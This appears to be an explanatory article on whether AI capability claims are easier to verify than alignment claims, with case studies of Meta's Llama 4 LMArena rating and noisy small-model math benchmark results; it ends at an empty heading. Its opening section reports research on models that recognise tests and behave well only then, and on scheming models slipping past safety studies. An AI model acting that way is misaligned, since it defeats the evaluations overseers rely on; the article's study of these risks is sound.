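# Overstated and irreproducible AI capability claims, and whether capability progress is easier to verify than alignment progress

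## The claim that capability progress is easier to verify than alignment progress

Capability progress in artificial intelligence (AI) lets systems do more than earlier systems could, such as solve harder mathematics problems, write longer programs, or work for hours without help. Alignment progress makes systems more likely to act as their developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. Many writers on AI safety believe that capability progress is easier to verify because test scores establish whether a model has become more capable but not whether it has become more trustworthy. This claim is the *verification asymmetry*.

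This claim matters most to people who expect AI systems to take over AI research. Developers improve a system fastest on work whose quality they can check. If capability work is easier to check than alignment work, automation will speed up capabilities first, and methods for keeping powerful systems under control may arrive too late. But the claim also assumes that published scores are reliable evidence of capability, and inflated or irreproducible results are common enough that this assumption needs testing.

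### What goes into a capability claim

A *capability claim* is a public statement that a model or a training method can do something, or does it better than before. Most capability claims are based on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. For example, a simple benchmark might have 100 algebra problems, each with a single number as its answer, and score a model by the percentage of its final answers that match the answer key.

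Whether 70% is progress depends on the *baseline*, the score of the model or method it is compared with. If last year's model scored 60%, the new one is ten points better. But if an outsider reruns last year's model with more space to write out its working and it scores 68%, the improvement shrinks to two points.

The outsider changed the *harness* (some researchers say "scaffold"), the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and limits. Adding a calculator to the harness might raise the same model's score from 70% to 80%. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and comparing two models can mislead when their harnesses differ.

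*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, answers or close paraphrases in a model's training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. If a teacher posted 20 of the 100 problems online with worked solutions, the model may recall those solutions instead of doing the algebra, and its score of 70% doesn't show how many correct answers came from recall.

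A *base model* is a language model before the reinforcement learning under discussion. In the simplest case it has only learned to continue text, so after the prompt "What is 17 times 24?" it may give an answer or write more quiz questions. Reinforcement learning then has the model attempt many problems and adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a reward. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check of the final answer. For the question above, a short program compares the model's last number with 408 and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The program ignores the working, so a model that reaches 408 through two mistakes that cancel out earns the same reward as one that multiplies correctly.

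### The argument for the asymmetry

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, states the thesis carefully. It places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Fuzzy tasks cause trouble when human judgement on them is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research has many tasks of this kind. Fuzziness alone does little harm. People would struggle to define a bus exactly, for example, but can see at once whether a photograph contains one.

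On this account, capability research aims at properties that are "generally easy to measure, resulting in tight feedback loops". Researchers train a model, run it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. The equivalent signal for alignment would be whether a deployed model takes a misaligned action, but nobody can safely test this by giving a powerful model the chance to do serious harm. Researchers instead use *alignment proxies*, measurable stand-ins for how a model would behave when it matters, such as honesty tests, readings from inside the network, attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, and experiments on weaker models. Somebody must then judge how closely each proxy tracks that behaviour, which is itself a fuzzy task.

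Combining the evidence is hard too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model is not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). To illustrate with numbers, suppose each study has a 50% chance of missing a scheming model. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand. If they all assume the same theory of how models behave, and so either all miss it or all catch it, the chance is one in two. A reader of the papers may be unable to tell which case applies.

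Other sciences have recovered from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can count on recovering in the same way, because an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the mistake.

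*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues at Griffin's institute, bases its whole thesis on this claim. It describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient tests it directly but may kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may mislead. For capabilities, the trade-off looks mild. A developer who wants an economically productive AI could reward it for raising the value of a virtual trading account, a real one, or a company by any legal means. Each step measures the goal more directly and puts more at stake, yet even at the last step an irresponsible company could collect some feedback and carry on. Alignment may have no such series of steps, because nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training.

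Griffin grants that capability research also has fuzzy tasks. It is hard to judge a research idea in isolation, but Griffin says the answer "eventually cashes out in improved performance on benchmarks". This argument depends heavily on the benchmarks, because if scores can rise without a gain in ability, a bad idea can raise them too.

People who think capability progress is easier to verify can point to checks beyond benchmarks. Customers who pay for a model find out whether it does their work, so revenue should eventually expose an unfounded capability claim, and one day the output of chip factories and power stations might do the same on a larger scale. On this view, alignment has no such check and depends on human judgement throughout. The argument seems right over years, but it helps less over weeks. Revenue also depends on a model's price, marketing and competition, so a sales figure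 cannot settle whether a ten-point gain in algebra was real.

Lermen (2026) makes the claim most bluntly in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, writing that capability gains are "easier to score and to verify". Lermen's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks. The strongest publicly reported model scored around 20% when the benchmark came out in 2024, and several systems had passed 85% by early 2026. Lermen also cites "the inability of a model to fake high performance". Alignment tests lack that protection, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Lermen cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being evaluated in about 1% of test transcripts, while probes of its internal state found signs of such awareness in 29%.

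Capability progress is easier to verify than alignment progress as far as deliberate pretence goes, because a model cannot pretend to know an answer that it does not know. But its score can still overstate its ability if it recalls leaked answers or exploits a fault in the scoring program.

Carlsmith shares these worries, but in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* he sorts research by how people evaluate it rather than by whether it concerns capabilities or alignment. In "number go up" research, a clear metric either improves or does not. In what he calls normal science, the questions are fuzzier, such as whether an experiment was good or a hypothesis fits the data, but people can keep correcting their answers with experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, people can only think and argue, and humanity has a much weaker record of reaching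 agreement that way.

Capability research has plenty of metrics, but it also requires taste, interpretation and the invention of hypotheses. Alignment research has metrics too. For example, a laboratory can measure how often a model flatters its users and train the model to do it less. Much of the rest of alignment research seems to Carlsmith to resemble biology or physics, with some advantages: researchers can examine a model's internals, run experiments at the speed of a computer, and often use less computing power than capability experiments need. He still thinks such work is harder to evaluate than work scored by a plain metric. He worries most about the conceptual part, which includes defining agency, describing threats that nobody can yet test, and combining evidence into a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough to use. Mistakes there may also have worse consequences,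 because researchers can try again after a failed training run but might not get that chance after a flawed safety case. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* breaks the comparison down further, separately rating five safety areas and five capability areas on seven factors that make an area easier or harder to speed up.

Carlsmith's qualification makes the thesis harder to support. If a rising score on an algebra test is enough to verify capability progress, a falling rate of flattery is enough to verify alignment progress. The objection that the flattery test may miss what matters applies equally to the algebra test.

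### Checking an answer and finding one

The phrase "asymmetry of verification" also has another meaning. In his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses it for the difference between how hard a task is to solve and how hard a solution is to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Sometimes checking is harder. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it does people good would take years. Preparation can shift the balance, since an answer key or a thorough set of test cases can make a slow check fast.

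Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to solve it. He lists five properties that help:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- the check can rank solutions, and not only pass or fail them.

If the law is right, it provides a mechanism for the worry about automation, because RLVR needs checks of this sort. But it does not show that capability claims are easy to verify. A program can instantly confirm that 17 times 24 is 408, but the claim that a model is good at algebra also covers problems that haven't been written yet. Even if 100 answers are checked perfectly, the model may have seen them before. Wei also remarks that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become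 popular, so capabilities may seem easy to measure partly because of what researchers choose to measure.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth objects to this kind of selection. Many people take the idea that checking is easier than solving from the theory of computation, particularly from the class of problems called NP. But NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so anyone who reasons from it has already picked the favourable cases. Wentworth's counterexample is programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

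Critics replied in the comments that a customer who asks for a program that halts and gets an unreadable one can reject it and demand one that obviously halts. They added that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has found it. For example, someone who claims to have found a security hole can demonstrate it by breaking in. Defenders of the post responded that this helps only with flaws that someone points out. To confirm that software has no security holes, the checker must rule out every possible attack, and an adversary will look for the case the checker missed.

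There is good reason to expect capability claims to be easier to check than alignment claims, so long as the test problems are fresh. "This model can solve algebra problems" tolerates exceptions, so a decent sample of fresh problems can support it well. "This model never deceives its users" covers every situation the model will meet, and one counterexample disproves it. However, a capability score is easier to discredit than to certify. A single file of leaked answers in the training data casts doubt on the score, while proving that nothing leaked would require searching the whole training set, including for paraphrases.

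### Three senses of "verified"

Someone who calls a capability claim "verified" may mean only that another party can reproduce the score, within random variation, by running the same model on the same test in the same harness. Apart from access to the model, the questions and the settings, this mostly takes computing time.

A stronger meaning is that the score reflects ability rather than leakage (contamination), luck or selection. The effect of luck depends on the number of questions. If a model answers each of 100 independent problems correctly with probability *p*, its score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100). That is 4.6 points when *p* is 0.7 and 4.9 points when *p* is 0.6. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of √(4.6² + 4.9²), or about 6.7 points. The ten-point gain in the toy example is only one and a half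 times that, and two equally good models would differ by ten points or more about one time in seven. Comparing the models question by question can narrow the uncertainty, but only if someone publishes the individual answers.

Selecting the best result adds to the problem. If a developer tests 20 versions of a model, all with a true success rate of 70%, and publishes the best score, that score will be about 78% on average, assuming the versions' errors are independent. An outsider who reruns the winning version on the same questions with the same settings may well get 78% again, even though about eight points of that score are due to chance.

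The most demanding sense is that the ability carries over to real work. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that current benchmarks may overestimate or underestimate how well AI systems can automate AI research. The toy benchmark has the same weakness. Engineers tend to encounter algebra inside a half-finished spreadsheet, with no label on the unknown quantity. To learn whether the model helps, evaluators would have to watch engineers work with and without it, perhaps for weeks.

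A clean asymmetry would mean that capability claims are easy to verify in all three senses and alignment claims are not. Reproduction is unlikely to separate the two fields, since an honesty score is about as easy to reproduce as an algebra score. The thesis therefore depends on the other two senses. It must be clearly harder to tell whether a high honesty score reflects honesty, or only recognition of the test, than whether an algebra score reflects skill at algebra. It must also be clearly harder to tell whether the honesty lasts once the model is in use than whether an engineer using the model gets more done.

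Capability claims would support the thesis if outsiders checked them within days, without special access, and most held up, while alignment claims stayed unsettled or were corrected only after release. Prominent claims of capability gains would count against it if the gains mostly disappeared under scrutiny, if only the developer could have checked them, or if the claims stood for months before anyone corrected them. So would alignment claims that outsiders tested quickly and decisively.

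The number of exposed errors would be a poor guide to how easily capability claims can be verified, however, because every inflated score that outsiders have caught is also a case in which checking worked. A field with weak checks would produce few scandals because its errors would stay hidden. The time, money, effort and access that each correction required are better evidence.

### Five questions for any claim of progress

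The same five questions fit a capability claim and an alignment claim, which makes the two comparable:

1. What did the developer or researcher claim? "Our model scores 78% on this test" and "our model is better at algebra" need different evidence, and announcements often slide from one to the other.
2. What check did anyone apply? A rerun tests reproduction, a set of fresh problems tests for leakage, and a trial in a workplace tests whether the ability carries over.
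3. Who could run that check? Anyone with a computer can rerun a model whose files are public. Only the developer can search a private training set.
4. How long did correction take? Some errors come to light within days, others after other researchers have built on them for a year.
5. How much of the claimed progress was left? If the new model's true rate turns out to be 69% and last year's model stays at 60%, the developer exaggerated a real gain. If last year's model also reaches 69% under fair conditions, there was no gain to exaggerate.

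## Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard

On 5 April 2025, Meta announced that a version of its new language model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where members of the public compare chatbots. That score put it in second place. A week later, the version Meta had released to the public ranked 32nd. Outsiders noticed within days that the two versions differed, but they learned about how Meta had chosen the scores it published much later and in much less detail.

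### How votes become ratings

Researchers from several universities started LMArena in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the site chooses the two models, and the visitor may continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote, so visitors cannot vote for a brand. Because visitors write the questions themselves, there is no answer key to leak. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), by the platform's designers, describes the ranking method and promises to publish 100,000 votes for other researchers to study.

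A simple percentage of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical method for rating competitors from the results of paired contests. It gives each model a strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, the probability that a visitor prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

Software finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, then rescales them to resemble chess Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a model that leads by *d* points wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A 20-point lead gives a 53% chance of winning a battle, and a 100-point lead gives 64%.

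The method can compare two models that have never been matched against each other, because it assumes that if A tends to beat B, and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Each rating has a confidence interval, and a model's rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Models with similar ratings can therefore share a rank.

The ratings measure which answers visitors prefer, which is related to ability but not the same thing. A visitor who can't check a proof may vote for the answer with the clearer headings. LMArena's *style control* setting adjusts the ratings for features such as answer length and formatting.

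### April 2025

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd*, published on 5 April 2025, announced two models, Scout and Maverick. Meta released both models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, for download the same day, so anyone with a powerful enough server could run exactly the models Meta had released. Meta promoted Maverick's ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena".

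Few readers would have guessed from the word "experimental" that they couldn't download that version. By 7 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), several testers had noticed that Maverick performed differently on LMArena than on other platforms, even when they used the standing instructions that Meta recommended. *Llama 4*, an Interconnects newsletter article from the time, traced the difference to Meta's own sentence. The LMArena entry was a different model that Meta hadn't released. The article called the results "fake", which goes too far, since real visitors had cast the votes, although for a model the public couldn't get.

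LMArena responded on 8 April in a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reposted on his blog. "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers," LMArena wrote. It said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also published more than 2,000 battles, promised to test the public version, and said it was updating its rules to prevent a repeat.

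In the published battles, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. With style control switched on, it fell from second place to fifth. On 12 April The Decoder reported that the public version ranked 32nd. Length and formatting seem to explain only part of the gap between the two versions, although the rankings come from different tables and aren't exactly comparable.

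LMArena shares some of the blame. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, and that Meta had labelled its entry experimental. But a year earlier LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, had published a policy limiting the leaderboard to models that other people could use, through open weights, a public API or a public service. The experimental version appears to have met none of these conditions. If so, LMArena had grounds to keep it off the leaderboard before anyone complained.

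The released Maverick was still a respectable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, ranks it 15th of the 101 models it was tracking at the time of release. The testing company Artificial Analysis put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Artificial Analysis then had to correct its own scores, which had understated the performance of Meta's models. It had been marking multiple-choice answers wrong when a model wrote "The best answer is A", and accepting that wording raised Scout's index from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50.

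Maverick did worse on long documents. In a story comprehension test by the company Fiction.live, it answered 28.1% of questions correctly on texts of 120,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), compared with 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Two allegations

While testers were comparing the two versions, an anonymous poster claimed to have resigned from the project because Meta's leadership had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the later stages of training, according to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. Doing so would deliberately contaminate the training data. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied that "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to online services that had not yet set up the new models properly.

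Nobody has published evidence that settles this charge, and only Meta could search the training data. Poor results on fresh tests would be consistent with the charge, but an ordinary model could also produce them if the evaluation harness were badly configured.

The other allegation concerns which models Meta tested, not what it trained them on. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said Meta's team had used "different models for different benchmarks" to get higher scores. According to The Decoder, the journalists added that this had come out almost immediately after the release. That is true of LMArena, but LeCun referred to more than one benchmark, and he did not say which ones or how much each score had gained.

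LeCun was well placed to know, but he was also in dispute with his employer. Small (2026) reports in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'* that in the same interview he criticised the manager Meta had placed above him and said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization" after Llama 4. Fortune (2026) later wrote that Meta itself had admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores. LeCun does not say in his quoted remarks that Meta trained on test questions, so he does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, since a company can use a different model for each benchmark without training any of them on the answers.

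### Private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), a separate investigation published at the end of April 2025, suggested how much choice Meta had had among models. It examined about two million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, mostly using data that LMArena had published or shared. Because that data left out models still in private testing, Singh and colleagues also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, at about 150 a day, and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. LMArena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the questions did not affect the ratings.

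*The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, all tested shortly before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43. Google had 10 and Amazon 7, and no academic laboratory had any. The attributions are approximate. Four of Meta's 27 rest on only one or two answers about who made the model, and a model that another company had built from Llama might also name Meta. The abstract of the paper's NeurIPS version attributes the 27 variants to "one provider".

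Singh and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, since several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began investigating after noticing that a Cohere model appeared in surprisingly few battles. They never saw the private scores, so the count of 27 variants shows that Meta had many to choose from, but not that 1417 was the highest score among them.

Singh and colleagues call this kind of private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena rejects both parts of that charge in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It also says Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had tested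 none before its researchers began investigating the leaderboard.

In the same reply, LMArena promises that a future version of the rules will "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants. This weakens its case a little, because a small laboratory that read the earlier rules might not have known it could do so, even if every provider had the same permission. Neither side has shown how many providers knew.

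### What picking the best variant adds

In the introduction's toy example, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good models scored eight points too high. The same effect applies to ratings. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that one variant's measured rating falls below *x*. The probability that all *N* independent ratings fall below *x* is *F*(*x*)^*N*, which is smaller than *F*(*x*) whenever *F*(*x*) is strictly between 0 and 1. The highest of several ratings is therefore higher on average than a single rating, even if the variants are identical. Singh and colleagues prove this for two or more variants whenever chance affects the ratings.

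For example, suppose that Meta had tested 27 variants, each with a true rating of 1300, and that each measured rating had a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring variant would score about 1320 on average, 20 points above its true rating. The excess would be about 15 points with ten variants and 22 with 50, so the first ten variants would account for most of it.

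The excess also depends on the number of votes. Against evenly matched opponents, and ignoring ties, about 1,200 votes give a standard error of 10 points. With 3,000 votes, the standard error drops to about 6 points and the expected excess for the best of 27 variants drops to about 13. Votes cast after release reduce the excess further. If a variant gained its 20 extra points from 1,200 votes and then received 2,000 more, the excess would fall to 20 × 1,200/3,200, or 7.5 points.

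Singh and colleagues reported a much larger effect from a simulation. Their paper gives it as about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. LMArena objected that the result depended entirely on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen. In LMArena's own simulation, which used real Arena data, the best of 50 identical variants gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. The rough method above gives 14, but LMArena's estimate is better for variants of equal strength.

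However, real variants differ, and Singh and colleagues note that a developer usually finishes with several candidates, each better at different tasks. If the true ratings of the 27 variants had a standard deviation of 20 points and measurement added a standard error of 10, the measured ratings would have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points. The top-scoring variant would then score about 45 points above the average variant. On average, about 36 of those points would be a real advantage and 9 would be luck.

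LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the real advantage is not a problem, because part of a benchmark's job is to help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the developer releases the winner, but the comparison is still unfair to a rival that tested only one variant. The 36 points also show that visitors to one website preferred the winner, which may not be better at other work. The defence fails in Meta's case because the public never received the model with the high rating.

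In a small experiment on the real leaderboard, Cohere also submitted two identical copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. The intervals of about 20 points either way imply standard errors of about 10 or 11, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable. But a company that could publish only the higher score would still have gained four places without improving its model. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

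In both of Cohere's comparisons, neighbouring models were about four points apart. If that spacing held near the top of the leaderboard, Meta's 30-place fall from second to 32nd would represent more than 100 points. Picking the luckiest of several equally good variants could account for perhaps a fifth of that. Most of the gap must have come from differences between the customised model and the released one.

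### Unequal votes and missing models

Private variants also give the provider data from real users' prompts in each battle, so a company with many entries collects more of them. Singh and colleagues found that on some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while the highest figure for any model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. They estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google's 19.2%.

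LMArena said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies often make those models. It also said the researchers' figure of 8.8% for the share of open models was too low because it left out open-weight models such as Llama, and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The disagreement is now small, because the revised paper gives 29.7% to open-weight models and 8.9% to fully open-source ones, or 38.6% together.

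Removing models from battles can affect the ratings of those that stay. Singh and colleagues found that LMArena had officially retired 47 models, but that 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing. The retired or inactive models included about 88% of those with open weights and 80% of the proprietary ones. Removal does little harm if visitors keep asking similar questions. But if the questions change, a removed model's earlier wins don't show how it would do on the new questions against models it never faced.

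The questions on the site changed over time. The share of prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues simulated such a change with four models and two kinds of task, gradually shifting the battles from one task to the other. Removing one model halfway through produced a different ranking than keeping it. This shows that removals can distort a ranking, but the simulation did not measure how much they had distorted LMArena's. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

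### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues also tested whether access to Arena data helps a developer score well. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model in the same way, except that Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the paper's headline relative gain of 112%.

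On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on Arena data had improved the model's answers to Arena prompts, as judged by GPT-4o, but not its general knowledge score. Some of the gain may come from repetition, because the prompts visitors write can be partly predictable. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

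LMArena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment did not measure gains on the leaderboard itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the human ones. That is good evidence that it usually puts models in the right order, but weaker evidence about a model trained on prompts of this kind, because training could raise the model's scores from the GPT-4o judge more than its scores from people. A direct test would need human votes on all three copies. Arena data probably helps, but until someone collects those votes, nobody outside the large companies will know by how much.

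### The rules now

LMArena's September 2025 rules (LMArena, 2025) limited the leaderboard to publicly available models but did not require developers to confirm that the tested and released models were the same. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, requires a developer that wants a place on the leaderboard before general release to confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. The developer must also release the model publicly within two weeks. If the two versions turn out to differ, Arena removes the model and can list it again only after a new evaluation.

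Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently newer version, keeps these conditions. It also says that once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or prevent Arena from publishing the score.

Developers may still test several private variants, receive the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't like. Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score and to limit each provider to about three private variants at a time, but Arena has adopted neither proposal. Instead, if a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. In its reply to the paper, LMArena promised to wait for 2,000 fresh votes when a provider had tested more than 10 variants. The current rule applies regardless of how many variants were tested,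 but it doesn't set a minimum number of votes.

These rules would probably have caught Meta's entry. They work less well for models that run only on the developer's servers, because outsiders cannot inspect the weights to check the written promise.

### The five questions

Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick by citing an LMArena rating of 1417 for an experimental chat version of the model. The claim was literally true, but it misled people about the model they could download, which was a different version.

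Users first compared the answers on LMArena with those from the released model, which required no access to Meta's records. LMArena then ran the released model through the same voting process. Meta said that Maverick could run on a single server, and people without one could use it through online services. Because Meta had published the weights, it could not quietly replace the released model once the complaints began. Outsiders found the mismatch within two days, and the corrected rank followed within a week.

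Meta's choice of which scores to publish was much harder to check. Singh and colleagues needed three months of automated questioning to count the private variants, and they still could not see the ratings. Nine months after the release, LeCun, a departing executive, told a newspaper that Meta had used different models for different benchmarks. No outside test had forced this disclosure, and Meta has not published the private results. The allegation that Meta trained on test questions remains unresolved.

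Maverick fell from second place to 32nd on LMArena once the released version was tested, although it ranked higher among contemporary models on other tests. Outsiders could check which model had earned the original rating because they had a copy of the released one, but they had no similar way to check how Meta had chosen the numbers in its announcement.

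## Small reasoning models whose reported gains fell within measurement noise

When outsiders re-tested a group of models from academic papers on mathematical reasoning in April 2025, many of the reported gains shrank or disappeared. Such papers look much easier to check than Meta's leaderboard rating, because researchers usually publish their models and test them on public questions with known answers. Meta earned its rating with a model that nobody outside the company could download.

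Most of the models were based on the work of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a large model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It also trained smaller models to imitate R1's worked solutions, a process called *distillation*. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Distill below), has 1.5 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor (GPU). Academic groups soon trained it further with reinforcement learning and reported large improvements.

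In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, Dang and Ngo (2025) reported that their model Open-RS3, after training that cost about $42, scored 46.7% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 difficult problems for school students. R1-Distill had scored 28.8%, and OpenAI's much more expensive o1-preview 44.6%.

### The same model, tested twice

A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A number called the *seed* determines the random picks, so the same model can solve a problem with one seed and fail it with another. Two settings control how random the picks are. A higher *temperature* gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and *top-p* limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total,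 such as 0.9.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much these details matter by testing nine models. Six had 1.5 billion parameters. These were R1-Distill and five models that other groups had trained from it with reinforcement learning, including three versions of Open-RS. The other three had 7 billion parameters and had been trained on R1's worked solutions. Except when studying the effects of hardware or software, they ran every model in the same software package on the same type of GPU, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. The tests were AIME 2024, the 40 problems of the 2023 American Mathematics Competition (AMC), and the 500 competition problems of MATH-500.

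| What changed | Largest effects on the score |
|---|---|
| Seed (20 runs per model) | 15 points on AIME, 13 on AMC |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Hardware (five computing clusters) | 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 for a 7-billion-parameter model, both on AIME |
| Evaluation software (two packages) | 4.5 points for one model on AIME, none for another |

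Hardware can affect a model's score because processors round their arithmetic slightly differently. A tiny difference can change one token, which then changes the rest of the answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores differed between clusters even when averaged over several seeds.

The paper's text gives the standard deviation across seeds as 5 to 15 points. Most of the standard deviations in its final results are smaller, at about 3 to 8 points on AIME 2024, so the larger figures seem to describe the gap between a model's best and worst runs. Even 5 points is large in a field where papers announce gains of that size. Those papers also used different settings. Some averaged 64 answers per question while others took one, and temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7.

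### Why more runs cannot replace more questions

Much of the noise comes from the small number of questions on the exam. AIME has only 30, each worth 3.3 points. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each one, the standard error of its score is √(0.3 × 0.7/30), or about 8 points, compared with less than 5 points for the 100 questions in the introduction's toy example. The standard error of the difference between two such models, tested on separate sets of questions, is about 12 points.

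Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. Repetition helps, but only with part of the error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates *prediction noise*, which comes from the random choices a model makes while answering a given question, from *data noise*, which comes from having only a sample of the possible questions. If *pᵢ* is the model's chance of solving question *i*, and a test has *n* questions and *K* runs, the variance of the average score is

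[mean of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)] / (*nK*) + [variance of *pᵢ*] / *n*.

More runs increase *K*, which affects only the first term. Suppose a model always solves the same nine questions and always fails the other 21. It will score 30% in every run, but next year's exam might contain six questions it can solve, or twelve, and no number of runs on this year's exam will show which.

R1-Distill averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The total standard error for one run is about 8.3 points, of which the choice of questions contributes √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs cuts the variation between runs from 4.8 points to 1.5, but the total error only falls to 6.9, and no number of runs could bring it below 6.7. These figures treat the exam as a random sample from a larger supply of similar problems, which is only roughly true.

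Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of the data noise, because a hard exam lowers both scores. Some noise remains, since these 30 questions may happen to suit one model better. Testing both models on a second exam is a good check on that.

### What the re-test found

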